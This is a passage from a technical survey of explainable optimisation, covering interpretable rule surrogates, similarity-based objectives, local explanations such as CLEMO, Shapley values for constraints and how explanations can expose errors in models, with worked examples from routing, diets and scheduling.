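Goerigk and Hartisch tested their rules on shortest-route problems. In small artificial networks with five underlying traffic patterns, the exact method's four-route rules scored about five percentage points higher than the greedy method's on the cases used to build them. The gap was smaller on new cases. With twenty cases, the exact method took about a hundred times as long as the greedy one.

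On larger artificial networks, they compared the greedy rule with a method that also prepares four routes but can assign them to cases in any way, readable or not. Given enough past cases, the readable rule scored only about three points lower on new cases. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the other method had to stop after the same computing time.

The results were much worse on recorded traffic. The data cover 1,308 road segments in Chicago, with 4,363 snapshots of traffic speeds over 46 days. Goerigk and Hartisch built rules from half of the snapshots for 100 pairs of starting points and destinations, and tested them on the other half. The average score was 17.6% with two questions and four routes, and 2.7% when the questions could refer only to the day and the time. Their conclusion that readable rules lose only a few percentage points therefore holds for the artificial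 networks, where it compares two ways of using four routes. In Chicago, the rules missed most of the time that solving afresh would have saved. The scores don't measure that time in minutes, and it may be short if one route is nearly the best on most days.

### Leaving the details to the user

In *Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization*, Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues (2024) let each leaf contain an outline instead of a complete solution, since people rarely give directions road by road. For a drive across Chicago, the outline lists the districts to pass through in order, and the driver picks the roads. For a budget, it gives each department an amount, and the managers pick the projects.

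An integer program can choose the tree and the outlines together, but it usually failed to prove optimality within 15 minutes. The faster heuristic has four steps:

1. Solve every past case and note the outline of its solution.
2. Calculate what each outline would cost in every other case.
3. Keep the few outlines that together give the lowest total cost.
4. Train a standard classification tree to pick the right one.

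On artificial 9 × 9 street grids divided into nine districts, trees with four outlines scored about 90% on new cases, compared with 52% for trees with four exact routes. On 12 × 12 grids, the trees with exact routes scored 18%, while those with outlines stayed close to 90%.

Goerigk and colleagues also returned to the Chicago street network, with much better results than before:

| Traffic | What a leaf contains | Facts the rule may use | Score on new cases |
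|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Exact route | Day, time and all road segments | 17.6% |
| Recorded | Exact route | Day and time | 2.7% |
| Artificial | Exact route | Day and time | 40% |
| Artificial | List of districts | Day and time | 86% |

Part of the improvement comes from the traffic in the later test, where the day and time determined which of four traffic patterns applied. A rule based on the day and time could therefore distinguish the patterns. The example tree that the paper uses to introduce the idea scored 89%, slightly more than the 86% from the integer program, which used only ten past cases.

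The scoring also favours the outlines because it assumes that the driver always finds the best route within the outline. When an entire grid counted as one district, the outline scored 100% even though it gave the driver no guidance. Goerigk and colleagues acknowledge that real users may choose worse routes, and that the right amount of detail depends on what those users know. For example, a courier can follow district names that would mean nothing to a tourist.

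A smaller tree can do better on new cases than a larger one. In tests on choosing items within a budget, two-leaf trees from the heuristic nearly always did better on new cases than four-leaf trees from the integer program, probably because the smaller trees adapted less to the peculiarities of ten past cases.

### Rules that calculate a share

A tree with four leaves can give only four different answers, which is a drawback when a decision should change gradually. Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten (2026), in *Sparse Linear Surrogates for Interpretable Budget Allocation*, use the example of a factory that divides its monthly budget between maintenance and new products. If machine failures disrupted a share f of production, the rule might be:

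share for maintenance = 0.6f + 0.2

Maintenance then gets 26% of the budget when f is 0.1 and 50% when f is 0.5. A tree that only tests whether f is at most 0.5 would treat both months the same.

To keep such rules short, Goerigk and colleagues limit either the total number of coefficients, the number per budget category, or the number of different facts the whole rule uses. They tested all three limits with 16 items in four categories. The exact method usually reached its one-hour limit, while a heuristic took a fraction of a second. The heuristic solves each past case, fits the budget shares with Lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero), and trims the result.

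With 24 coefficients, the exact method's rules were nearly optimal on the ten cases used to build them but did not generalise well to new ones. Limiting the number of different facts a rule could use reduced this problem. Goerigk and colleagues conclude that sparse linear rules can outperform trees with two levels of questions. But the linear rules are harder to use, because a manager needs a calculator to apply even one with eight coefficients and a constant for each of four budgets.

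The printed rule can also differ from what the organisation does. The shares must fit within the budget for all past cases, but in a new case they may add up to more than 100%, or one may be negative. The program then sets negative shares to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose new products always get 60% of the budget and failures have never disrupted more than a third of production. In a month with f = 0.5, the rules allocate 50% to maintenance and 60% to new products, which the program rescales to about 45% and 55%. A maintenance manager who checks her budget against the printed formula will find that she received about 45% instead of 50%.

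### Staying close to past decisions

Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, keep the solver and change its objective. They call a solution explainable if it resembles what the organisation did in similar cases, and minimise

α × cost + (1 − α) × difference from past decisions

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, and a past decision counts for more if its circumstances were closer to the present ones.

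On the third dry day in the route example, A costs 13 and B costs 12. Suppose the company took A on the first two dry days, and a route's difference increases by 1 for each past decision it departs from. With α = 0.5, A scores 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, and B scores 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. The solver picks A, and the dispatcher can tell the driver that the company took A on the last two dry days. Choosing the route with this explanation adds 1 to the route cost. If α is above two-thirds, the solver picks B.

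The calculation is often no harder than before. When the difference depends only on which items two solutions contain, the extra term lowers the cost of items that past solutions mostly used and raises the cost of the others. The original solver still works if it accepts the altered costs. Routes are an exception, because the cost of a road can become negative, and the shortest-route problem is then NP-hard in networks with loops. Even so, Aigner and colleagues needed at most a few seconds for the Chicago road network.

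Similarity is rated on a scale where 1 means as close as possible to the five most similar past cases. In an artificial network of two districts joined by three bridges, the shortest route had a similarity of about 0.7, and raising this above 0.9 made the route about 20% longer. With recorded Chicago traffic, the shortest route had a similarity of 0.75, and a route with full similarity was less than 3% longer. These percentages are relative to the optimum, so they do not contradict the low scores of the decision trees in the same city.

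The test measured how closely a route resembled past decisions, not whether anyone understood it, so "explainability" is too strong a name for the result. Aigner and colleagues warn that a badly chosen feature can make the measure worthless. For example, a feature that records only that a route uses some road out of the starting point gives every route a perfect score. They also warn that repeating past decisions can be unfair, such as when the same people always get the unpopular shifts. Their model allows negative weights, which push the solver away from decisions that the organisation does not want to repeat.

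The facts used to judge whether two cases are similar also matter. *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues, 2025) looks for a small set of facts such that cases that are alike on those facts have similar solutions. For each candidate set, the program finds the nearest neighbours of every past case and adds up how much their solutions differ.

This approach can make a useless fact look ideal. If a fact never varies, all cases are equally close, and a program that can break ties freely will pick neighbours with matching solutions. Aigner and colleagues avoid this with a second version that breaks ties in the least favourable way.

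Finding the best set is NP-complete. The exact model worked with ten past cases and six candidate facts, but with twenty cases it often had an optimality gap of 80–90% after an hour. They therefore used a local search that swaps facts in and out, and tested it on 200 recorded cases at a time. To isolate the effect of the facts, they ignored travel time when choosing a route and looked only at similarity:

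| Test in Chicago | Candidate facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | 121 regions and road segments | A few facts often led to shorter routes than comparing every road |
| Whole city | 110 regions | Slightly longer routes than comparing every road |
| Trips within the southern part | 110 regions | Shorter routes than comparing every road |

Selection helped in the south because the full comparison included traffic in the north, which was irrelevant to the trip. A dispatcher can also explain a choice more easily by citing traffic in a few regions than by citing speeds on more than a thousand road segments.

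### What a reader can check in advance

The main argument for a readable rule is that it needs no further explanation and people can audit it before anyone uses it. Goerigk and Hartisch add that workers can see from the rule when to expect overtime. The 2024 paper on outlines goes further and states that readable rules make missing constraints, miscalibrated thresholds and unintended biases "immediately apparent to non-experts". Neither paper includes a test of this with people.

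The cattle feed problem supports part of the claim. If maize costs €0.20 a kilogram and soya meal costs more than that, the following rule is always optimal for the model, so its price of interpretability is zero:

- If soya meal costs at most €0.80 a kilogram, feed 8 kg of maize and 2 kg of soya meal.
- Otherwise, feed 16 kg of maize.

A farmer who reads the second line may object that his cattle can't eat 16 kg. His objection reveals a missing constraint, since the model sets a minimum weight of feed but no maximum. He would not have seen this ration in the solver's answer or an explanation of it, because the solver returns a different ration at the present soya price of €0.50. The rule shows what the model would do in conditions that have not yet occurred, whereas an explanation of a single solution does not.

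The rule does not help him find a wrong number. If the maize is damp and contains only 7% protein, both rations are short of protein and the threshold should be about €1.14. But protein does not appear in the rule, and €0.80 looks as plausible to a farmer as €1.14. The price of interpretability does not reveal the error either, because it compares the rule with the solver's answers to the same faulty model.

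### Thresholds without reasons

Goerigk and Hartisch concede that the finished rule is interpretable but the procedure that produces it is not. In Chicago, when they allowed only one question and two routes, the question concerned a single road segment in 91 of 100 cases. Many of these segments lay along the shore of Lake Michigan. They guess that traffic there may be constantly heavy and therefore a reliable signal. A driver could follow such a rule without knowing why a road she never uses should decide her route.

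A threshold may also be arbitrary. Suppose the two wet days in the route example had 4 mm and 9 mm of rain and the dry days had none. Any threshold from 0 mm up to just under 4 mm gives the same total of 51, so a program that returns 2 mm has simply picked the midpoint.

Rules that do equally well on past cases can differ in how much a misreading raises the total cost. *Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten, 2024) gives an example with two routes, each made up of two roads, and five past cases. The rule "take A if its first road costs at most 5" is optimal in every case and costs 36 in total. But if someone misreads a cost of 10 as 5, the rule leads to a route that costs 18 instead of 4, and the total rises to 50. Another possible rule, "take A if its first road costs at most 5 and its second at most 6.5", also costs 36 with correct readings,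 but misreadings of up to 5 in total can raise this only to 43. The paper gives 41 as the worst case for its own safer tree. This cannot be right, because wherever the two routes differ in cost, taking the more expensive one adds at least 7.

Goerigk and colleagues find safer trees by alternately solving for the best tree given the misreadings considered so far and for the most harmful misreading of that tree. They report that the safer trees perform only slightly worse when readings are correct and considerably better when they are not.

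Analysts can partly answer the objection about thresholds by printing more than the rule. Beside "2 mm", they could give the range that would have worked equally well and the past days on each side of it. For the cattle feed, they could add that €0.80 is based on 10% protein in maize and 40% in soya meal. The farmer could then compare those percentages with the results of a feed test.

### Cases the rule has never met

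A prepared solution can also be infeasible in a new case. For the charity with three vans, suppose no past load exceeded 4 tonnes. The rule "up to 3 tonnes, hire van 2; otherwise, hire vans 1 and 2" is optimal for loads of 3 and 4 tonnes, but vans 1 and 2 could not carry the last tonne of a 5-tonne load. Goerigk and Hartisch extend their model so that each solution is feasible for the past cases that reach its leaf, but it may still be infeasible for new ones. Their tests varied only the travel times and kept every route open, so they do not address this problem. Kurtz and colleagues note that research on this approach has mainly considered changes in the objective.

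A prepared solution may violate the constraints, so the simplest remedy is to check it before use and call the solver if it fails. Outlines reduce this risk because the user can adapt the details. Aigner and colleagues' similarity term avoids it because the solver still has to meet every constraint.

### Choosing between a rule and a solver

A readable rule works best for decisions that recur often, depend on a few facts that people can observe, and have only a few good answers. Before adopting a rule, the organisation can calculate how much worse the results would have been in past cases and decide whether that loss is acceptable. A loss of 2% probably would be. Goerigk and colleagues recommend outlines when the people who carry out the decisions know the work and have the authority to choose, and complete solutions otherwise.

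Using a solver and explaining its solutions afterwards works better when small changes in the data require very different solutions, or when constraints are tight. Four prepared crew rosters would not be enough for the Dutch railway if its timetable kept changing. A rule for future cases is also of little use for one-off decisions, such as where to build health centres.

A similarity term suits organisations that trust their past decisions and want to avoid upheaval. Boston's plan for new school start times would have scored badly on it. But the term also favours repeating past mistakes. If the farmer corrects the protein figure for his maize, the term will still favour feed with as little protein as the constraint allows, because that is closest to his old rations.

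An organisation can also use a solver for daily decisions and a readable rule to check the model. The analyst builds the rule from a wide range of possible data, including prices and loads that have not occurred yet, and asks the people who know the work to read every line. The farmer could find the missing weight limit this way without using the rule to feed his cattle.

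## Explaining heuristic searches and other black-box optimisers

Most of the methods described so far need something from the solver or the model, such as shadow prices or constraints that an analyst can drop one at a time. Many optimisers provide neither. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of solutions, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for many generations. A local search changes one solution in small steps. Other programs score each candidate by running a simulation, or use a neural network trained on earlier solutions. An analyst can still change the input of any of these optimisers, run it again and compare the solutions.

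A planner may want to know which inputs most affected a solution, for instance whether one customer's large order caused the long delivery route. She may also want to know how the search found that solution and whether it would find it again. This second question matters little with an exact solver, because every completed run reaches the same objective value, but a heuristic may return a different route when run again on the same data.

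### Perturb, rerun and fit

Machine learning has a standard way to find out which inputs matter, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, adapt it to optimisers:

1. Draw many versions of the data close to the present ones.
2. Run the optimiser on each version, and record its decisions and the objective value.
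3. Give each run a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the present data, exp(−d²/ν²), where ν controls how fast it shrinks.
4. Fit a simple formula to each decision and to the objective value, making the weighted squared errors as small as possible.

The formula is usually a weighted sum of the data, and its coefficients are the explanation. For a yes-or-no decision, it gives a probability. Unlike the readable rules of the previous section, it is never used to make decisions.

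Otto and colleagues show what can go wrong with a tiny problem. In everyday terms, a workshop has 10 hours and wants to make as many units as it can. Product 1 takes 4 hours a unit and product 2 takes 4.1, and part-units count. The best plan is 2.5 units of product 1. Suppose an analyst doubts the 4.1 and tries five values, with weights chosen to keep the arithmetic short:

| Hours for product 2 | Weight | Units of product 1 | Units of product 2 |
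|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 1 | 0 | 2.70 |
| 3.9 | 2 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 4.1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4.3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |

If h is the number of hours for product 2, the best-fitting lines are:

- product 1 ≈ 1.75 + 4.17 × (h − 4.1)
- product 2 ≈ 0.78 − 4.39 × (h − 4.1)

At 4.1 hours the lines predict 1.75 units of one product and 0.78 of the other, which would take 10.2 hours. At 4.5 hours they predict a negative amount of product 2. The optimiser never mixes the products in these runs. It switches from one to the other at 4 hours, and the lines average over the jump. A planner who trusted the slopes would expect every small change in product 2's time to change the plan, but the plan stays the same until that time falls to 4 hours.

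The fit printed in the paper is further off. It predicts 0.11h units of product 1 and 0.59h of product 2. At h = 4.1 hours, making these amounts would take 11.7 hours, 17% more than the workshop has. The formulas have no constant term, so both amounts rise with h. A reader would conclude that the workshop makes more of product 2 as production slows, when it actually makes less.

Separate fits can also give inconsistent costs. Suppose a courier can take route A for 10 or route B for 11, and the analyst tries costs of 8, 10 and 12 for A, with equal weights. The optimiser picks A twice and B once. At the present cost of 10, the lines fitted to the route choices predict two-thirds of a trip on A and one-third on B, which would cost 10.33. The line fitted to the total cost predicts 9.67. Otto and colleagues prove that linear fits cannot produce this mismatch if the objective is a weighted sum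 whose coefficients stay fixed.

### Penalising the contradictions

Their method, CLEMO, fits all the formulas together and minimises, over the weighted runs,

prediction error + λ₁ × (predicted cost − cost of the predicted decisions)² + λ₂ × total violation of the constraints

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The optimiser can be a black box, but the analyst still needs a written objective and constraints to calculate the penalties. If only a simulation can tell whether a plan is feasible, the last term is hard to use.

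Otto and colleagues compared CLEMO with separate fits on three kinds of problem. For the knapsacks and the delivery routes they ran the optimiser on 1,000 altered versions of each problem, with random changes scaled to 20% of each number. Lower figures mean fewer contradictions:

| Problem and optimiser | Cost mismatch, separate fits | Cost mismatch, CLEMO | Constraint violation, separate fits | Constraint violation, CLEMO |
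|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, exact | 112.52 | 6.91 | 54.55 | 21.08 |
| Knapsacks with unrelated values and weights, exact | 0.24 | 0.08 | 5.49 | 0.01 |
| Delivery routes, heuristic | 12.35 | 11.77 | 802.55 | 780.26 |

CLEMO's strongest result is on the knapsack problem, where it removed more than 99% of the constraint violation across 40 problems with 25 items each. The prediction error rose by 10–12% according to the results table, or roughly 20% according to the text. Small decision trees predicted the solutions better than either method, but their predictions were far less consistent with each other.

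The delivery problem had 16 customers and 4 vehicles, and Google's OR-Tools heuristic searched for 5 seconds per run. This is the only test on a heuristic, and the gain was 3–5%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper calling it significant. CLEMO also predicted the yes-or-no decisions slightly better than the separate fits did. That should be impossible if the separate fits had reached their optimum, since they minimised only prediction error. Part of the small gain may therefore come from the separate fits not having reached their optimum.

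Coherence is also a weaker property than faithfulness. A formula might predict a plan of 1.25 units of product 1 and 1.22 of product 2, which would use exactly the workshop's 10 hours, but the optimiser would never return that plan.

For the delivery routes, the explanation was that the total cost depended mainly on the distances from the depot to the furthest customers. Otto and colleagues varied only the demands and the distances to the depot, so a distance between two customers could not have appeared in the explanation, however much it mattered. They also discard any altered problem that has no solution. An analyst should count the discarded problems, because a demand figure is worth checking if small increases in it often leave no feasible plan.

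### Influential numbers and doubtful numbers

A list of the most influential inputs looks like a list of what to check. In the cattle feed problem it would be a poor one. Raising each number by 10% and solving again changes the cost of €2.60 as follows:

| Number raised by 10% | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Protein requirement | +€0.16 |
| Price of maize | +€0.16 |
| Price of soya meal | +€0.10 |
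| Weight of feed | +€0.10 |
| Protein in maize | −€0.08 |
| Protein in soya meal | −€0.07 |

The wrong number, the protein content of the damp maize, comes fifth out of six. The farmer reads the prices off an invoice, so they can't be far out, but the protein content of maize varies with the harvest and the weather. The order changes if he varies each number by as much as it might be wrong. Varying the maize's protein content between 7% and 13% moves the cost by about €0.24 either way. If the other quantities are accurate to within 5%, none of them moves it by more than €0.08, so the maize comes first.

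This requires no new method, only a different choice in the first step. But someone has to state how uncertain each number is, and a farmer who is sure of his 10% will give it a narrow range, which moves it back down the list.

### When chance looks like an effect

In an earlier example, one machine had two 5-hour jobs and the other had four 2-hour jobs. This schedule takes 10 hours, and no single move or swap shortens it, although a 9-hour schedule is possible. Suppose a local search starts each run from a random schedule, and gets stuck at 10 hours in half of its runs and reaches 9 in the other half.

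An analyst lengthens one short job from 2 to 2.1 hours to see how much its length affects the schedule. The best possible schedule now takes 9.1 hours, and the poor one still takes 10. If her first search found the 10-hour schedule and the new one finds the 9.1-hour schedule, she will report that lengthening the job saves 0.9 hours, when the whole saving arose because the new search happened to start from a better point.

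Averaging over many runs removes the error, but slowly. The true average effect is 0.05 hours, because the longer job adds 0.1 hours in half of the runs and nothing in the rest, while single runs differ by almost an hour. She would need more than 700 runs with each job length before the effect was twice its standard error. Starting both searches from the same random schedule needs far fewer runs. As long as the altered job does not divert the search, each pair differs by 0 or 0.1 hours, and a handful of pairs is enough. Sometimes it will divert the search, so a shared random seed makes a fair comparison more likely but does not guarantee one.

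Fitting a formula to 1,000 runs averages out much of this noise for strong inputs, but the estimates for weak ones remain unreliable. Even with an exact solver, the random choice of altered data affects the explanation. Otto and colleagues explained each knapsack problem ten times, drawing new altered data each time. On average, two of these explanations shared about 45% of their top-ranked inputs when the items' values and weights were unrelated, and about two-thirds for the other types of problem. Separate fits did about as well. The paper has no such test for the delivery heuristic, whose search adds further variation.

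### Dividing an outcome among constraints

Because a rule either applies or does not, an analyst can test it by switching it off. When there are several rules, the analyst needs a way to divide the outcome among them. At a 2023 workshop of ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling, Tsuchiya and Hamamoto of Hitachi proposed using the *Shapley value* from game theory. This method adds the rules one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each rule with the average change that adding it makes to the outcome.

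In the example of the two nurses with jobs of 1, 2 and 1 hours, the manager's rules are that nurse 2 may not do job 2 and nurse 1 must do job 1.

| Rules in force | Shortest possible makespan |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 hours |
| Nurse 2 may not do job 2 | 2 hours |
| Nurse 1 must do job 1 | 2 hours |
| Both | 3 hours |

Each rule adds nothing when it comes first and an hour when it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = half an hour. The two values sum to the hour that the rules add together.

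Lifting either rule saves the full hour, but a manager could easily misread these values as meaning that lifting one would save only half an hour. Suppose instead that the rules were that nurse 1 must do jobs 1 and 2, and that nurse 2 may do only job 3. Either rule is enough to push the makespan to 3 hours, so the values are again half an hour each, but lifting only one rule saves nothing. Since the best action can be different even when the values are the same, the analyst should also give the manager the four makespans.

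That is practical for two rules, but n rules require 2ⁿ runs. In *Accelerated Branch and Bound Method for Explainable Optimization-Based Scheduling* (2024), Tsuchiya and Hamamoto reduce the work in each run by reusing solutions found under other combinations of rules and by checking only whether some optimal schedule has the feature that puzzled the planner, without computing the schedule in full. They report shorter computing times on a typical staff assignment problem. The method relies on an exact solver, so it does not work with a heuristic.

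In *Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling* (2024), Mischek and Musliu switch off objectives instead of constraints. Their laboratory schedules have five objectives: few jobs, preferred staff, few people per project, punctuality and short projects. A planner sets a weight for each and often gets an unexpected schedule. Switching the objectives on or off gives only 32 combinations. For each one, the program picks the best schedule from a stored set of good ones, found beforehand by a form of local search, so it does not need to search again.

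If punctuality is poor, the planner can use the Shapley values to find the objective that harms it most, then lower that objective's weight or raise the weight for punctuality. Mischek and Musliu tested five such strategies on 27 cases, targeting each objective in turn and repeating each test ten times, for a total of 1,350 trials per strategy. They conclude that following the suggestions helps improve the target objective.

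This can reveal when a weight has unintended consequences, a kind of mistake that the argumentation frameworks for schedules missed. However, it relies on the stored set of schedules. If the search never found a punctual schedule with few people per project, the values will show a conflict between the two goals that may not exist.

### A network that imitates the solver

Some control systems need a new solution every few seconds, and a neural network can predict one faster than a solver can compute it. *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems* (Lee and Mitrai, 2026) explains such predictions for a chemical reactor. Each solution sets the inflow at 20 points in time, half a minute apart, to keep a concentration close to its target. There are limits on how fast the inflow may change.

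Lee and Mitrai solved 10,000 versions of the problem and trained a network on 85% of them. The network's input is a graph that connects each variable to the constraints that contain it. In the case they examine, the predicted inflow was off by 0.75 litres per minute on average, or 2.4%. A second program then searches for a small part of the graph from which the network still makes nearly the same prediction. The search takes about two seconds per decision, and the predictions from the smaller graph differed from the originals by 0.34 litres per minute on average.

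For the first inflow decision, the most important connection was to the equation that determines the next concentration, which makes sense. The upward limit on changes in the inflow ranked third, although it was not binding, and the downward limit, which was binding, ranked fourth. An equation near the end of the period ranked second. Lee and Mitrai suspect that this happened because the network mixes an average over the whole graph into every prediction, or because the explanation program stopped at a local optimum.

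The ranking of the data is harder to defend. The upper bounds on the variables came second, after the time index, yet they were the same in all 10,000 problems, so the network could not learn what a different bound would do. The limits on changes in the inflow came third. The paper's scaling formula divides these limits by the upper one, and since the lower limit is always minus the upper, the results are always −1 and 1. If the code follows the printed formula, the network never received the actual limits.

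Lee and Mitrai state that they explain the network, not the solver. This is the right choice if the network controls the reactor. An engineer who wants to know why the solver chose an inflow should look at which constraints bind, as with any other model.

### How the search got there

A genetic algorithm may score many thousands of candidates before it stops, and an analyst can use these existing scores to build an explanation. One way is to fit a surrogate, a model that predicts a candidate's score from its decisions. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (2024) cites work by Brownlee that uses a Markov network, a graph of the decisions that affect each other's value, which the user can inspect. When a slow simulation scores the candidates, designers often already have a surrogate to reduce the number of runs, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling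 for Simulations* (2026) surveys ways to make such surrogates understandable.

The record is biased because a good search spends most of its time near good solutions. In the three-van problem, a search might settle on van 2 early, so nearly all recorded plans would include it. A surrogate fitted to those plans cannot show what van 2 contributes.

Other methods map the search. In a *search trajectory network*, each node is a solution or a group of similar ones, and the connections show the steps from one to the next. Plotting several runs on one map shows whether they end in the same place. *Explainable Benchmarking for Iterative Optimization Heuristics* (2024) also describes using principal component analysis, which combines many decisions into a few measures, to show which features dominate the population in each generation.

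If ten runs end in ten different schedules, the planner should not read much into the details of any one of them. Ten identical schedules are more reassuring but don't prove that the result is good. A search that always begins with both 5-hour jobs on one machine and all four 2-hour jobs on the other will end at 10 hours every time. On real problems, even feasibility can depend on the run. In a separate test, Mischek and Musliu ran five variants of their search on 33 laboratory problems, with five two-hour runs on each problem. The variants found a feasible schedule in between 73% and 85% of runs.

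A simpler summary is the list of decisions that all the best solutions share. In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, a review of the field, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) relate this to the "backbone" of a logic problem, the part that is the same in every solution. One reason they give for explaining solutions is that a solution may merely exploit an error in how someone defined the problem. A list of shared decisions can reveal such an error. If the twenty best rosters all give the same nurse every night shift, the manager can see that the model has no rule about fairness, whereas with a single roster she might have thought it was chance.

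### Effects of the algorithm's settings

A heuristic's result also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the planner's problem. One way to measure their influence is *functional analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in results among the settings and their combinations. Suppose a genetic algorithm reaches these average costs, where mutation is the rate of random alterations:

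| | Low mutation | High mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Small population | 110 | 104 |
| Large population | 102 | 100 |

The overall average cost is 104. Population size moves the cost by 3 in either direction, mutation by 2, and the combination of the two by 1. The squares of these effects are 9, 4 and 1, so population size accounts for 64% of the variation (9/14), mutation for 29% and the combination for 7%. Zhou and colleagues describe software that does a similar analysis with Shapley values for many algorithms and test problems.

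A planner would mainly use this to compare the sizes of effects. If changing a customer's order alters the cost by 2, and running the search with a larger population alters it by 6, she would gain more from a better search than from an explanation of the order.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a test that can reveal a fault in the algorithm. The analyst runs the algorithm on an objective that gives every solution a random score, so no region is better than another and the final solutions should be spread evenly. If they cluster, the algorithm is biased towards part of the range whatever the problem. For instance, a program that moves every out-of-range value to the nearest limit could have this bias, and a planner might mistake its extreme recommendations for a feature of her data.

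### Testing an explanation with new runs

No proof stands behind any of these explanations, so an analyst has to test them on the optimiser itself:

1. Run the unchanged problem with at least ten random seeds, and note how much the cost and the decisions vary.
2. Keep some of the altered problems out of the fit, and compare the formula's predictions with what the optimiser does on them. The formula should at least beat the prediction that nothing changes.
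3. Repeat the whole procedure with new draws and new seeds, and keep only the inputs that stay near the top.
4. Change the top-ranked input by itself, run several seeds, and see whether the result moves as predicted.

The price of this depends on the optimiser. Fellahi measured 2.3 milliseconds to drop a constraint from a linear program with 200 constraints and solve it again. The delivery heuristic takes 5 seconds a run. At those speeds, one computer would need about this long:

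| Task | Runs | Linear program | Delivery heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds, unchanged data | 10 | – | 50 seconds |
| One local approximation | 1,000 | 2 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Ten repeats of it, to test stability | 10,000 | 23 seconds | 14 hours |
| Shapley values for 10 constraints | 1,024 | 2 seconds | 85 minutes |
| Shapley values for 20 constraints | 1,048,576 | 40 minutes | 61 days |

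For a heuristic, the planner should run the ten seeds first, because they take less than a minute and may make the rest unnecessary. If the routes differ as much between seeds as between versions of the data, she should let the search run longer before asking anyone to explain its answer.

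## Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can help someone find a mistake only if it contains some sign of the mistake and the person notices it. Worked examples can show whether the sign is there, but it takes experiments to learn whether people notice it, and researchers have run few of these on schedules, routes or plans.

### Which explanation could expose which fault

| Fault | Example | What could expose it | When it stays hidden |
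|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Damp maize entered at 10% protein | An explanation that prints the number, read by someone who knows the true one | The explanation leaves the number out |
| Mistaken constraint | A minimum purchase from an expired contract | The conflict behind a refused request that is known to work; the saving from dropping the constraint | The constraint does not affect the present solution |
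| Missing constraint | No limit on how much a cow can eat | The solution itself, or a readable rule | The present solution happens to respect the limit |
| Wrong objective | Rosters that give no weight to variety | A list of the goals and weights; several near-optimal solutions side by side | People see one solution and its cost |
| Solver error | A plan reported as optimal when a cheaper one exists | A proof that another program can check; a second solver | Nobody checks |
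| Poor heuristic result | A 10-hour schedule where 9 hours is possible | A lower bound; runs with other random seeds | Every run gets stuck in the same place |
| Arbitrary choice among ties | A district without a health centre that could have had one at no extra cost | Solving again with the request added | Nobody asks |

An analyst can find solver errors, poor heuristic results and ties by computation, checking the solution against the model. Errors in the data, constraints or objective are part of the model itself, so a faithful explanation repeats them. To find them, a reader has to know something that isn't in the model.

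Constraints can be wrong in many ways. *OptArgus* (2026) uses several language models to look for errors in optimisation models written by a language model. It has separate labels for a limit set at the wrong level, a sum over the wrong range and a wrong cutoff value. Any of these errors can leave the answer unchanged. In an example from *ORGEval* (2025), a faulty model limits a car maker's total output to 40 vehicles by mistake. When production capacity is 80, the correct and faulty models both recommend 40 SUVs, for a revenue of $2,000. When capacity is 200, the correct model recommends 100 SUVs, for $5,000, but the faulty one still recommends 40.

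A planner who checked only the first answer would find nothing wrong with it. A list of binding constraints would be more useful because it would include the false limit, which 40 SUVs meet exactly. But the 40 SUVs also use up the capacity, so the solution is degenerate and the solver could report a shadow price of zero for the false limit.

*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) examined 359 optimisation models that were written by the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave the correct result. Four of them, or 1.1%, contained a modelling error. One used a single figure for bandwidths that differed by direction. The share is small, but the researchers could set aside every model that gave a wrong result because the benchmark problems had known answers, which a company with a new model does not have.

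### A typing error in the diet data

Suppose the fat requirement in the diet problem should be 3.5 g, but someone left out the decimal point and typed 35. With the correct figure, energy would be the only binding requirement. The cheapest source of energy is supplier 1's wheat, at 300 ÷ 330 = 0.909 per kcal, so 100 g of beans would be worth 335 × 0.909 = 304.5, and 100 g of rice would be worth 360 × 0.909 = 327.3.

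| | With 35 g typed | With the true 3.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest ration | 1,750 g of wheat | 636 g of wheat |
| Cost | 5,250 | 1,909 |
| Binding requirement | Fat | Energy |
| Price at which supplier 2's beans tie | 150 | 304.5 |
| Price at which her rice ties | 75 | 327.3 |

Supplier 2 asks what she would have to charge. According to the weak counterfactual explanation, she would have to cut her price for beans to 150 and her price for rice to 75. The explanation passes its test, and the two prices give no sign of a typing error. If she follows the advice, she will earn 337.5 for the 100 g of beans and 250 g of rice she wanted to sell, when she could have charged about 1,123.

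The list of binding constraints is more useful because it shows that the fat constraint alone determines the ration. A nutritionist would want to know why, and would probably check the 35 g figure first. She might also suspect that a food is missing, as it is in the published problem, where 35 g is correct. She can use the list to see where to look, but because it is the same in both cases, she has to find out for herself whether the number or the choice of foods is at fault.

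A conflict can show the user the number that is wrong. Three conflicts rule out supplier 2's request, and one of them consists of her beans, the cost limit and "at least 35 g of fat". But the solver may instead return the conflict that involves energy, which doesn't include fat.

The opposite typing error is more dangerous and harder to see. If people need 35 g of fat and someone types 3.5, the model's solution is 636 g of wheat, which contains 12.7 g of fat, about a third of what they need. The fat requirement no longer binds, so its shadow price is zero, and it appears in none of the conflicts that rule out supplier 2's request. Explanations usually concentrate on the constraints that determined the solution, and a requirement entered far too low is not one of them. An analyst can guard against this by also printing the slack constraints, with their limits, and asking someone who knows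 the subject to read them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

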